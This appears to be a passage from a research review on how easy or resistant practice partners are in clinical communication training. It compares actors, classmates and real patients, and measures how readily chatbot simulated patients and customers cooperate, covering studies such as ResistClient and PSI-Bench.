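The first three rows are averages on a five-point scale, and the rest are average counts, which the researchers scaled up to 20 minutes for shorter recordings. Taken at face value, the gaps in the first three rows correspond to effect sizes of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7, which are large or nearly so. Yet the veterinarians kept using some of their skills with real clients. On the farm they offered more than twice as many simple reflections, and more affirmations, both of which the method encourages.

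Bard and colleagues analysed only what the veterinarians said, not what the actors said, so it is unknown whether the actors agreed too quickly. The actors' instruction to start out undecided may matter more, because motivational interviewing is designed for people who are undecided about a change. The actors were also undecided about one clearly defined problem, whereas a real farmer might have had several problems or have already decided what to do about them. The actors could therefore have given the veterinarians more openings to use the method without agreeing any more quickly than real farmers.

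Bard and colleagues offer several other explanations. A veterinarian who has advised a farmer for years may fall back into the role of expert, which is harder to do with a stranger who knows how the scene is meant to go. On the farm, the veterinarian also has animals and herd records to attend to while talking. The veterinarian and client were the same sex in 81% of the simulated consultations and 44% of the real ones, and earlier research links same-sex pairs to more equal conversations between doctors and patients. The telephone may also help, since people sometimes judge emotion better from the voice alone.

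People may also perform for the assessor. Bard and colleagues cite research in which general practitioners exaggerated their empathy in simulated consultations, and a study that found similar exaggeration in role-played police interviews. If the veterinarians were doing this too, a more stubborn actor might not have closed the gap, and might even have widened it by giving them more chances to display patience.

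Although the scores differed, Bard and colleagues concluded that the veterinarians ranked similarly in both settings. They sorted the veterinarians into four groups by training and skill, and only five of the 36 changed group between the simulated and real consultations. However, the 18 who recorded before the course all belonged to a single untrained group, because none had reached the higher levels in either setting. The five who moved must therefore have come from the 18 trained veterinarians, more than a quarter of whom changed group. The researchers also set lower thresholds for the farm visits, since few veterinarians would have met the original ones.

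They then tested whether the groups predicted what real farmers said. Farmers spoke in favour of change 1.55 times as often with the six veterinarians who did best with actors as with the untrained ones. Grouping the veterinarians by their farm visits gave a similar ratio, 1.48. So performance with an actor seems to provide some information about effects on real clients. But the evidence is thin. Neither grouping made a statistically significant difference overall, and neither predicted how much farmers argued against change. The comparison is also between trained and untrained veterinarians, so we learn little from it about whether sessions with actors can identify the better of two trained clinicians.

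### Actors who come round too easily

The scores don't show how the pretend clients behaved. Experienced clinicians who know how their own patients behave may be the best judges of that.

Green, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation*, asked 12 primary care physicians in Pennsylvania to try out new guidance on managing patients who take opioids for chronic pain. Each physician saw two patients, played by experienced actors over video, three times each within an hour to imitate a series of appointments. The patients had problems such as taking more than the prescribed dose, drinking, or using heroin and hoping to hide it. Interviewers then asked the physicians how the appointments had gone.

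Many physicians were impressed by the realism. One called the scenarios "totally realistic", and another was shocked by how fully the actors inhabited their roles. But some in the same study said that their own patients would not have gone along with the plan. One met "much harder stops" in practice, however good the rapport. Another said that "patients don't normally accept what you say so easily", and found the actors calmer, more reasonable and better informed about health than many real patients. These criticisms are similar to the complaint that chatbots are too agreeable.

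Green and colleagues suggest that the actors' training may be responsible, because it teaches them to recognise and reward skill. If so, the actors may resemble the generous but responsive patient in the worked example, and they would have gone easy on experienced physicians partly because those physicians were skilled.

There are other reasons for caution. The original guidance also covered aggressive behaviour, but the team left that case out after an advisory board of patients and professionals worried that the label was subjective and open to bias about sex and race. That may have been sensible, but it removed the patient most likely to be difficult. Physicians may also remember their most stubborn patients better than the many who quietly agreed. Each actor played someone new to the physician, whereas a patient who has seen the same physician for ten years may feel freer to argue. The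 interviews show that some physicians noticed a difference, but they did not measure how large or common it was.

An actor's manner can also affect results when students must resist someone other than a patient. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021), Violato, Witschen and colleagues asked students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine to help a senior doctor, played by an actor, put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The doctor persisted after the attempt had become dangerous. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor to stop, and not questions or suggestions. For some students, another actor played the patient's distraught sister, to give them more to cope with.

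An easy partner here would be a doctor who seems unsure of himself. A student might readily challenge him and look brave, then stay silent beside a consultant who snaps. To guard against this, Violato and colleagues picked men with an authoritative appearance, rehearsed the scene with them and gave the doctor an earpiece so that a facilitator could direct him. Even so, the number of students who object in such an experiment depends partly on how forcefully the actor plays the doctor, so it isn't a pure measure of their willingness to speak up.

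### Classmates who want it to go well

Classmates who play patients have an obvious motive to be kind, since they may play the clinician next. In *This Time It's for Real*, an essay for the Psychotherapy Bulletin, the psychologist Michael Hendery (2016) recalls that in practice interviews in graduate school "everyone was agreeable and talkative". The classmates gave long family histories with almost no prompting, and all of them got better, however clumsy the treatment. These interviews were the closest Hendery had come to doing therapy before meeting a real patient.

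Without the word "classmates", this account could be a complaint about a chatbot. But it is one person's memory, shaped for an essay about the shock of the first real session, so it can't show how common such classmates are.

Systematic observation gives different results. Watermeyer, Beukes and colleagues (2025), in *Medical students' communication skills in peer role-plays*, analysed 45 recordings made by 24 final-year students in South Africa. Students broke bad news in 21 recordings and used brief motivational interviewing in the other 24, on problems such as smoking, diabetes or addiction. They chose their own scenarios, and the recordings averaged about seven minutes.

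Most of the role-plays were unconvincing. The students seemed nervous and over-rehearsed, and in some of the audio recordings both students were clearly reading from a script. Only one pair played their parts naturally, and one of them cried during the scene. In another recording, the "patient" seemed to be a real patient with the condition being discussed.

In Watermeyer and colleagues' study, some classmates playing patients pressed the student doctor for answers, and at least one refused treatment for uncontrolled diabetes. The student doctor gave in, saying, "It's okay, we don't have to move mountains today". Watermeyer and colleagues do not report that the classmates gave in too readily.

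The scripts are arguably a worse problem than softness. When two students write the whole conversation beforehand, the quality of a question cannot change the patient's reply. The students knew, though, that a teacher would assess these recordings as coursework, which may have encouraged them to write a tidy scene. Only 24 of the 339 students in the year agreed to take part, and they may not have been typical.

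By contrast, the students that Bosse and colleagues surveyed rated their classmates' role-playing as highly realistic. Both findings could be true because the courses differed, but the raters differed too. Bosse's ratings came from students who had taken part, while the South African judgement came from researchers who watched afterwards. Participants may find a role-play realistic because they are occupied with it or because they like the person they are acting with.

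Some trainers try to avoid acting altogether. A revised manual from the Motivational Interviewing Network of Trainers (MINT, 2020) includes one trainer's advice that people learn better from "real play", in which the person in the client's chair talks about a change they are actually considering, than from role-play. The trainer had found that counsellors and actors do not usually behave as clients do. This is professional opinion rather than a measured result. A colleague with a real problem may still be unusually cooperative, but they don't have to guess how a person with that problem would answer.

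### Testing with actors and learning from them

The correlations and the veterinarians' scores come from studies that used pretend clients to measure skill, not to teach it. The Swedish veterinarians learned motivational interviewing through workshops, reading, and coaching on recordings of their own clients. Telephone calls with actors tested their skill. If the actors made the test too easy, the veterinarians' scores were too high, but that would not mean they learned less.

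A gap between role-play and reality could appear even after excellent training. Suppose a student asks open questions in every practice session with an actor, but in only half of her real appointments because the clinic is running late. Her scores would fall sharply with real patients, yet she might be doing far better than before the course. Training with a harsher actor would not have given her more time in the clinic. Equally, a clinician who learned nothing from practice could score the same in both settings.

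These researchers also did not deliberately vary how difficult the partner was. The actors and the real clients may have differed in difficulty, but they also differed in history, setting and stakes, and no statistical adjustment can reliably separate all of these. Trials that compare classmates with actors have the same problem, because an actor differs from a classmate in much more than willingness to agree. The South African recording shows a student giving up on a patient who refused treatment, but it can't show whether that experience would have made him persist the next time.

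## Experiments in which trainees practised with resistance

No trial found so far has randomly assigned trainees to practise with an easy or a resistant partner and then compared what they learned, though a more thorough search might find one. But researchers have varied how much a patient resists in a single interview, how much practice trainees get in responding to resistance, and whether an actor or a classmate plays the patient.

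### What resistance does to the interviewer

In *When smokers are resistant to change*, Francis, Rollnick and colleagues (2005) varied only the patient's resistance. At the start of a two-day workshop on changing health behaviour, they randomly assigned 32 practitioners to interview an actor briefed to play a smoker with either high or low resistance to giving up. Practitioners who met the more resistant smoker were more confrontational, with a median score of 2 against 0. The two groups did not differ significantly in their scores for empathy or for lecturing like an expert.

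A chatbot that always agrees can therefore hide a bad habit from a nursing student, such as arguing whenever someone says no. But Francis and colleagues stopped after one interview, so their experiment can't show what anyone would have learned from more interviews. Without correction, a student who kept arguing with the resistant smoker might only get better at arguing.

Clients also react to how a therapist treats them. Norouzian's doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Manage Resistance and Ambivalence* (2023), describes a 1985 experiment by Patterson and Forgatch in which therapists switched between directing and supporting the client within a session. Clients resisted significantly more while the therapist was directing them. Together, the two experiments suggest a loop in which the patient resists, the clinician pushes harder and the patient resists more. A simulated patient with a fixed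 level of resistance can lead the clinician to push harder, but it won't resist more in response.

### A workshop built around resistance

Westra, Norouzian and colleagues (2021) ran the trial that comes closest to testing whether practice with resistance helps, reported in *Testing a Deliberate Practice Workshop for Developing Appropriate Responsivity to Resistance Markers*. They randomly assigned 88 therapists to one of two free workshops in motivational interviewing, 44 to each. The therapists came from the Toronto area and had about four years' experience on average, and a third were still students. None had practised motivational interviewing under supervision before. Norouzian's dissertation, which uses the trial's data, describes the workshops in detail.

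Both workshops lasted two days and covered the same concepts, with the same demonstration videos and teacher, Henny Westra. The advertisements presented them as one workshop offered on different dates, and the therapists learned about the difference only after the final test.

The traditional workshop consisted mainly of lectures, demonstrations and discussion. Exercises and videos took up about 40% of the time, and some exercises were role-plays about responding to resistance. The therapists got little feedback on what they said in the role-plays.

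The other workshop applied the theory of deliberate practice. After half a day of teaching, the therapists spent the remaining time on exercises. Many exercises used video clips of 5 to 30 seconds in which a client disagreed, criticised the therapist or had not done the homework. Everyone thought of a reply, and several shared theirs. Westra explained which parts of each reply would reduce the client's resistance and which would increase it, then gave examples of ideal replies before the therapists tried again.

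In an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, Poulin, Norouzian and Westra (2022) give an example of the skill. A client says that relaxation exercises take a lot of effort and don't seem to help. A therapist who insists that they will work with practice gives the client something else to oppose. A better response is to say that the exercises never seem to have felt worth it, and to wonder aloud whether the client feels rather hopeless.

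The researchers tested the therapists in two ways. One was a written test in which therapists watched ten clips of resistant clients and had 45 seconds after each to write what they would say next. Raters scored each reply from −1 to 2. If Mr Hale said he was finished with his tablets, "You really do need them" would score −1. An open question about what had put him off would score 0, and a reply that showed an understanding of his frustration would score 1 or 2. Any reply that included advice scored −1, however sympathetic the rest of it was.

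The therapists also interviewed people who were undecided about making a change. Some were actors, all playing a woman who wanted to be more assertive with her friends but feared losing them. Others were volunteers with a real decision to make, most often about their studies or career, and they had 20 minutes to discuss it. Raters divided each volunteer's interview into 30-second pieces and calculated the percentage in which the volunteer clearly opposed the therapist.

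Therapists liked the two workshops equally, and both groups reported that their skills had improved. But observers rated the deliberate-practice group higher on every measure of performance straight after the workshops. Four months later, both groups had lost some skill, but the deliberate-practice group was still ahead. Volunteers resisted the therapists in that group less and rated them as more empathic.

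By four months, the two groups were about equally confident in their skills. Norouzian suggests that the traditionally trained therapists may not have realised how much skill they had lost. Measuring only self-efficacy at that point would have made the workshops look equally good.

An advantage that lasts four months is unusual in this field. Norouzian cites a review of 15 follow-up studies of training in motivational interviewing. Only two of them found that at least three-quarters of the therapists still showed a beginner's proficiency in the spirit of the method.

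The trial is more convincing than a test with actors alone because the volunteers were actually undecided. Decker and colleagues had found that scores with pretend clients poorly predicted scores with real ones. But the volunteers were an easier group than many clinics see, because the researchers had excluded people with major mental health problems and most were students who had signed up to discuss something they already felt unsure about. People sent to counselling by a court might respond quite differently.

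### What the interviewees said, and who benefited

Di Bartolomeo, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Rolling with resistance*, examined what the interviewees said in 60 of the four-month interviews, half from each workshop. They separated two kinds of statement against change. A smoker who says "I'd miss the breaks with my friends" may be describing an inner conflict, or may be retorting to a therapist who has just recommended quitting. Therapists from the deliberate-practice workshop drew fewer of these retorts.

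The distinction matters because clients can voice doubts about change even when therapy is good. Norouzian cites a study of therapy for severe anxiety in which statements against change were associated with poorer results only when clients used them to oppose the therapist. A simulated patient who voices no doubts would deprive a student of useful material to practise with, even if the student handled the conversation well.

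Norouzian's own analysis tested whether therapists needed to be good at this before they started. Everyone had taken the clip test before the workshops, along with a more general written test of empathy. Among the traditionally trained therapists, those with better starting scores on the clips met less resistance four months later. They also made fewer errors, defined as answering a doubt about change with advice, pressure or criticism. Therapists in the deliberate-practice group did well on both outcomes whatever their starting score.

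This result would be important for teaching because it suggests that lectures and demonstrations mainly help people who already have some of the skill. But the analysis was exploratory. Norouzian tested two kinds of starting empathy against three outcomes, and the workshops differed in only two of the six combinations. Neither of those two involved general empathy or how often therapists gave supportive replies.

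Some of the lasting advantage may also have come from what the therapists did after the workshop. Those in the deliberate-practice group reported practising the skills more often before the final test. According to Poulin and colleagues, therapists who kept their skill were more likely to attend supervision regularly and to review recordings of therapy, especially those of master therapists. These habits may preserve skill, or keen therapists may both keep up their skills and watch more recordings.

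### Resistance, practice or feedback

Westra and colleagues' trial does not isolate the effect of a resistant partner. The deliberate-practice group met more resistant clients than the traditional group, but it also made more attempts, got more feedback and heard more model answers. Any of these could explain the result. To separate them, the researchers would have needed another workshop with the same amount of practice and feedback but with clips of cooperative clients.

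The clips also could not react to what the therapists said, so the therapists learned from Westra's comments rather than from a client's responses. This is mildly encouraging for chatbot patients, since it suggests that even a partner who gives no useful reaction can be worth practising with if an expert comments on the attempts. Students who practise alone with a chatbot don't have that expert, so an automatic tutor would have to provide the comments.

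Norouzian describes two other trials in which undergraduates practised responding to difficult moments in therapy. Anderson and colleagues compared this practice with watching unrelated videos among 101 students. Perlman and colleagues compared it with 90 minutes of traditional training in cognitive therapy among 56 students. Students who practised did better on the skills they had practised. Because the comparison groups had no training in those skills, these trials are even weaker evidence about whether the difficulty of the client mattered.

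A 2025 trial by Chow, Lu and colleagues is more useful, because both groups met the same difficult clients. Simply Psychology's *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy* summarises it. The 72 participants, mainly psychologists in Singapore, had practised for an average of 11.6 years. They watched eight short videos of challenging moments in therapy and wrote a reply to each. In one group, two raters scored every reply and the participant received feedback based on the scores. The other group got no feedback and had to reflect on how they might improve their replies.

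The group with feedback improved more over the eight videos. The researchers also tested whether the improvement would carry over to new cases. It did when a new client had a familiar kind of problem, and when both the client and the problem were new, but not in the final video, which showed another new client with a familiar kind of problem.

Participants' ratings of their own replies were unrelated to the raters' scores, and those who received no feedback rated themselves higher throughout. So experienced therapists can meet a series of difficult clients, think about how they did, and still overrate their performance.

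Nearly half of the feedback group (19 of 39) dropped out, as did a third of the others (11 of 33). If the feedback had discouraged the people who left, the training would look more effective than it was. Written replies are also an easier test than conversation, because no client is waiting and the therapist can revise. Still, the trial supports the suspicion that feedback accounted for much of the benefit in Westra's workshop.

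### Trained actors against fellow trainees

If a more realistic partner teaches more, trainees who practise with trained actors should outperform those who practise with each other. Mostly they haven't.

Lane, Hood and Rollnick (2008), in *Teaching motivational interviewing*, randomly assigned health professionals at a two-day workshop to practise with either a simulated patient or a fellow trainee. Both groups reached the same level of skill. How trainees felt about their practice sessions had little to do with their skill. Mounsey, Bovbjerg and colleagues (2006), in *Do students develop better motivational interviewing skills through role-play with standardised patients*, ran a similar trial with 93 medical students learning to counsel smokers. The groups did not differ significantly in a final interview with a standardised patient they had not met.

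Failure to find a difference is weaker evidence of no benefit than it may seem. By the usual calculation, a trial with 46 or 47 students in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.58, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit that would still matter to a medical school.

In the German trial behind Bosse and colleagues' cost figures, the results favoured practice with classmates over practice with actors. Bosse, Schultz and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of using standardized patients or peer role play*, randomly assigned 103 medical students to practise with classmates, to practise with actors or to have no extra training. Students in the two practice groups each played the doctor in three sessions, talking with the parents of sick children. Many of the parents were difficult. One was angry about a long wait, another rejected a lumbar puncture and another opposed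 admitting the child to hospital. All the students then took an exam with six actors, and the examiners did not know which group each student was in.

The untrained group averaged 73.8 out of 100, below the actor group (78.0) and the classmate group (81.6). The effect size for the classmate group over the actor group was 0.71. About two-thirds of the classmate group's lead over the actor group came from one part of the exam, understanding the parent's perspective. The classmate group averaged 69.7 on that part, the actor group 59.8 and the untrained group 54.8. The classmate and actor groups scored nearly the same on exploring the problem and structuring the conversation.

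Bosse and colleagues attribute the difference to swapping roles. Students in the classmate group had also played the parent, and refusing a lumbar puncture for an imaginary child may have made it easier to ask a real mother what frightens her. A chatbot patient, however well it resists, does not give the student practice in the parent's role. The students had also attended about 40 sessions with standardized patients earlier in their degree, so a few more may have added little. Only one examiner scored each conversation, and the scoring took place immediately after the course, so the trial can't show whether the advantage lasted.

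In an earlier survey by Bosse and colleagues, students who had trained with actors felt better prepared for real parents (5.00 out of 6, against 4.29) and thought the training more useful, yet they later scored lower. A school that chose practice partners based on student feedback would therefore have paid for actors.

Bosse and colleagues divided each group's exam score by the staff hours and got 0.74 points per hour for practice with classmates and 0.45 for practice with actors. These figures understate the advantage of classmates, because students with no extra training already scored 73.8. If only the points gained over the untrained group are counted, practice with classmates produced nearly three times as many per staff hour as practice with actors.

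These trials undermine the assumption that a more polished performance must teach more. They do not show that soft partners do no harm, which would follow only if the classmates had been softer than the actors. Bosse and colleagues did not measure how readily either group gave way, and the briefing sheets told both groups to play parents who objected.

### From practice to real patients

All of these tests used actors, volunteers or videos. Trials based on patients' reports have had more discouraging results, even when the training was long and the actors were good.

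The largest experiment is a trial that Randall Curtis and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2013. They randomly assigned 391 doctors training in internal medicine and 81 trainee nurse practitioners to either a course on talking with seriously ill patients or their usual education. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the course consisted of eight four-hour sessions of teaching, discussion and practice with simulated patients and family members. The trainees practised conversations such as family conferences and discussions about resuscitation.

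There was good reason to expect success. In *Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness*, Bays, Engelberg, Curtis and colleagues (2014) evaluated a course for the same kinds of trainee. They recorded 145 trainees with standardized patients before and after the course, and found improvement in 8 of the 11 behaviours they counted, which concerned giving bad news and expressing empathy.

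Curtis and colleagues collected 1,866 ratings from real patients, who scored the quality of trainees' communication from 0 to 10. After the course, the average was 6.5 for trainees who had taken it and 6.3 for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.4 points, with a margin of error from −0.1 to 0.9, so the course may have had no effect or may have helped somewhat. Families' ratings did not improve significantly either.

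Patients of the trained group also reported more symptoms of depression, by 2.2 points on a 24-point scale after adjustment. Curtis said in an interview for *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners* that the team had not expected this and that the increase seemed greatest among patients of first-year doctors. Curtis also reported that the sickest patients did give the trained group better ratings. Both patterns concern subgroups, where chance differences are common.

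Several things could explain why the skills did not carry over to real patients. Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013) quotes the suggestion that the trainees had improved too little for patients to notice, or did not recall the training when they needed it. Alex Smith, a palliative care physician, doubts another proposed explanation, that patients are poor judges of communication, and points instead to working conditions. A first-year doctor may have been up all night with a pager going off every three minutes, whereas a practice session is a quiet 15 minutes with an actor. The course may also have given these doctors the confidence to start conversations about dying without enough skill to carry them through.

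If Smith is right, a more resistant actor would not have solved the problem. The trial also did not study the effect of easy practice partners, and talking about death differs from persuading someone to take a tablet. But it is still a useful standard for chatbots. A course with 32 hours of teaching and trained actors did not clearly improve patients' ratings, so a rise in students' scores with a chatbot does not show that patients would receive better care.

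In a smaller Swedish trial, *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues (2024) assigned 37 cognitive behavioural therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list. Each week, those on the course spent 55 minutes practising one skill in role-plays with each other. One of the skills was responding to resistance. A colleague might play a client who was starting to doubt that the therapy was a good fit. The therapist gave one reply, heard feedback and tried again.

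Before and after the course, the therapists' own patients anonymously rated how well they and their therapist worked together. These ratings fell somewhat in the trained group and rose in the waiting-list group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

This does not refute Westra and colleagues' result. The feedback came mostly from other participants, a master's student ran the course, and the therapists did not see examples of good replies during practice. Patients gave 120 ratings before the course but only 64 after it, and the two sets may have come from different patients. Handling resistance was only one of the skills taught, while the ratings covered the whole relationship. But Lagerberg and colleagues point out that Westra's team had no data from real patients, so nobody knows whether the Toronto therapists' clients would have noticed the difference.

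In a trial with first-year nursing students, *Effects of communication training on real practice performance* (2012) compared a course using standardized patients and a practical exam with one using peer role-play and a written exam. Clinical supervisors rated the students who had trained with standardized patients significantly higher, but real patients rated the two groups about the same. Supervisors may notice technique that patients don't, or may reward behaviour that matters little to patients. The practical exam could also explain the difference, since students tend to practise what an exam will test.

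When the JAMA trial appeared, Smith's hospital was starting a programme to train doctors on the job. The more senior trainees would lead meetings with real families while a specialist watched. They would get formal feedback after each meeting until they were ready to lead meetings alone.

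## Measurements of how readily chatbot patients yield

Researchers can measure how readily a chatbot patient yields without involving a trainee. They have a second program play the clinician, or replay a clinician's lines from an old transcript, and tally the patient's reactions. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but few researchers have recordings of real patients to compare the results with.

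### A simulated client built to resist

The most direct measurements come from *Beyond Compliance*, published in April 2026. Its researchers, most of them at Southeast University in Nanjing, built the simulated counselling client ResistClient and compared it with three earlier designs. They began by sorting clients' replies into five resistant and two cooperative types, drawing on a theory of client resistance from 1984 and the advice of licensed psychotherapists. The examples from Mr Hale are invented:

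| Type of reaction | What the client does | How Mr Hale might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling resistance | Takes over the conversation and rejects guidance | "No. I'll tell you what we're going to discuss." |
| Emotional resistance | Gets angry, breaks down or despairs | "Ninety minutes I sat out there!" |
| Defensive resistance | Questions the counsellor's competence or method | "Are you even qualified to ask me that?" |
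| Avoidant resistance | Changes the subject or buries the question in detail | "Did I mention my daughter's new house?" |
| Compliant resistance | Agrees vaguely without engaging | "Sure. I'll try." |
| Non-resistant reaction | Answers, but takes no initiative | "I stopped about a month ago." |
| Facilitative reaction | Opens up and explores the problem | "I think the tablets made me feel old." |

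The researchers then needed examples of resistance to train a model on. They had 1,849 sessions from a Chinese collection of real counselling conversations, but such collections seldom show clients resisting, which the researchers attribute to privacy rules and to curators leaving out difficult exchanges. So they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, summarise each client's history and look for moments when the counsellor might provoke that client, such as by giving direct advice to someone with a strong need for control. The model rewrote the client's replies at those moments as resistance, then adjusted up to three later turns to keep the conversation coherent. This produced 1,761 sessions containing resistance. Compliant resistance was the most common type and controlling resistance the rarest, which the researchers think fits a culture that values harmony and respect for authority.

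Training had two stages. In the first, a small open model called Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the rewritten clients. In the second, it had to reason before each reply about what in the client's history might cause resistance, how the client felt at that moment, and which of the seven reactions fitted. It wrote three candidate replies per turn. Four professional counsellors scored the reasoning and the replies, and training then favoured those that scored well. Training also rewarded replies that matched the reaction the model had chosen.

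### What the cooperation rates mean

For the main comparison, each simulated client played 50 people in full counselling sessions. The chatbot SoulChat2.0 was the counsellor, and another model determined when each session ended. The researchers measured the share of the client's replies that were cooperative.

The three rival designs also aim to make clients realistic. Patient-Ψ gives the model an account of the client's beliefs and coping habits, and tells it to reveal deeper concerns gradually. AnnaAgent adds a randomly chosen emotion at each turn. The third design, from *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025), gives each client a receptivity score, which the researchers kept low for this test.

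| Simulated client | Cooperative replies | Average turns per session | Realism (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| Low receptivity | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

AnnaAgent's rate is surprisingly high, given that its instructions said the client resisted the counsellor and was reluctant to accept help. Such instructions evidently don't ensure that a model will be difficult. With only 50 sessions each, the 1.5-point gap between the last two designs could easily be due to chance. ResistClient has a clearer lead in realism, which professional counsellors rated after chatting with the clients. The researchers found the low-receptivity client repetitive.

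Patient-Ψ's 87.9% rate of cooperative replies does not show how often it gave in, because a cooperative reply can be a plain answer to a plain question, and real clients give many of those. The researchers also treated a lower rate as better, although a client who always refused would then score best. Most importantly, they give no rate for real clients, so readers cannot tell how far 87.9% is too high or whether 60.8% is too low.

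The rates also depend on the test conditions. The researchers re-created the rival designs on a common base model and adapted the client profiles to suit each one, so the original systems might behave differently. A different counsellor would also have changed the results. In conversations with eight chatbot counsellors, ResistClient resisted in 38% of its replies to one and 52% of its replies to another. Human counsellors rated the four chatbots that met the least resistance as the most effective at handling it. This suggests that ResistClient adjusts its resistance to how well the counsellor handles it. But the raters could see how the client reacted, and may have marked a chatbot down because the client resisted.

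### Resisting at the wrong moments

A separate test examined when the models resisted. The researchers took 100 of the rewritten conversations, kept the counsellor's lines and had each model write the client's replies. They gave every model a description of the seven reactions and told it to decide from the context whether to cooperate or resist. Precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that came at points marked for resistance in the reference labels. Recall is the share of those points at which the model resisted.

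| Model | Replies that resisted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9% | 59.3% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.9% | 52.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 45.1% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 45.2% | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| ResistClient after the first stage | 39.4% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| ResistClient | 38.0% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

These figures imply that resistance was the correct response in about 34% of replies, according to the reference labels. GPT-5.1 resisted in 35.9% of replies. Multiplying that by its precision gives the share of all replies that resisted correctly, about 21%, and dividing the result by its recall gives 34%. The same calculation gives about 34% for the other rows. A client that resisted at random would therefore have a precision of about 34%, so the two small untrained models did little better than chance.

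GPT-5.1 did much better than chance, and it resisted slightly more often than the labels indicated. By this test, a large model given a description of resistance was not too agreeable overall, but two-fifths of its resistance came at the wrong moments. That could mislead a student more than general agreeableness would, because a student learns to lecture if the patient resists good open questions and responds well to lectures.

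The results for the untrained Qwen3-8B suggest that over-compliance doesn't come from the model alone. It resisted in 45% of replies here, while the re-created Patient-Ψ, apparently built on the same model, was uncooperative in only 12%. The conversations differed, but so did the instructions, which probably explain much of the gap. *Beyond Compliance* argues that changing the instructions makes simulated patients only superficially difficult. That may be true of how convincing their resistance is, but how often they resist seems easy to change.

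The reference labels also have problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both the resistant replies and the labels. When the four counsellors independently labelled a sample of 100 conversations, they agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately with the model (0.58). The model often mislabelled ordinary agreement as compliant resistance. Agreement rose to 0.72 after the researchers tightened the definition and added examples. Even so, the model had the most trouble distinguishing clients who agree from clients who only say they do, which is the distinction that matters most here.

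ResistClient also had an advantage, because the test conversations came from the same collection as its training examples. It may partly have learned when clients in that collection resist, rather than when real clients do. The four counsellors rated its resistance as more fitting than GPT-5.1's (1.58 against 1.35 out of 2), but they had also checked the labels and scored the replies used in training, so independent counsellors would be more convincing judges.

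### Depressed patients who recover by the fourth turn

Other researchers have compared chatbot patients with people, though not usually with real patients. For *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used conversations about depression in which actors or paid volunteers played many of the patients. They wrote profiles from these conversations, gave the profiles to simulated patients, and had a chatbot therapist talk with each simulated patient. They tested seven language models in two designs, Patient-Ψ and the counsellor-corrected system from *Roleplay-doh*.

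Another model sorted the patients' messages into three stages. In the problem stage, the patient is stuck and repeats the same story. In the transition stage, they begin to reflect on it, and in the change stage they show a new understanding or a clear emotional shift. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still in the problem stage. The simulated patients began to leave it by about the third turn, and their messages were turning positive by about the fourth. *PatientAct* (2026) likewise criticizes simulated clients for resolving their core issues within one session.

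This is better evidence of over-compliance than a cooperation rate alone because it includes a human comparison. The simulated patients sounded more consistently negative than the human patients in the early turns, then recovered too fast. They also wrote far longer messages, averaging 64 to 319 words depending on the model and design, compared with 18 for the human patients, and were more alike. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* likewise lists too little variety among the most common problems. A student who practised with several such patients might expect depression to lift predictably.

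Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations and usually preferred the one that Hoang and colleagues had scored as closer to the human conversations. But the human patients were partly acting, and real depressed patients might change faster or slower. The simulated patients also had a different therapist, a chatbot that could have produced some of the early recovery by hurrying towards solutions, although the pattern was the same with a second chatbot therapist.

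### Answering only what the doctor asks

Disclosure is easier to test than persuasion, since a grader can check whether each fact in a reply answers the question. In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 58 cases with sample dialogues from two Chinese training manuals for standardized patients. They asked several chatbot patients the doctor's questions from each dialogue, in the original order. GPT-4o then graded these replies and the manuals' own on eight criteria, including controlled disclosure, which means giving only the information the doctor requested.

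| Patient | Controlled disclosure (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Human standardized patients (from the manuals) | 98.5 |
| EasyMED | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 |

The researchers built EasyMED themselves. One part of it identifies which of 31 kinds of question the student has asked, such as when a symptom began or what makes it worse. Another part looks up the matching fact and puts it into a patient's words. If a student asks for the whole medical history at once, the system asks them to be more specific. EasyMED's good result suggests that a program can largely stop a simulated patient from reciting the case description. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close without these added parts.

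But a patient can pass this test and still disclose too readily. If a student scolded Mr Hale and then asked whether the tablets affected his sex life, an admission would still count as controlled disclosure, because the test checks only whether the student asked about the fact, not whether the student had earned his trust. Another criterion treats cooperation and emotional stability as signs of a good patient, so a Mr Hale who took offence might lose marks.

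The human standard is also unusual because it comes from manuals, which show how a standardized patient ought to answer. Real people playing the part presumably don't always answer that way. GPT-4o's grades correlated well with those of two clinical experts on 86 samples (0.81), but that figure is for overall quality, not disclosure specifically.

### Customers who do not walk away

The clearest comparisons with human behaviour come from outside medicine. In their customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures, such as how customers share information and react to mistakes, into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulated customer resembled people. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages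 were short, compared with 29% of people's. The service chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

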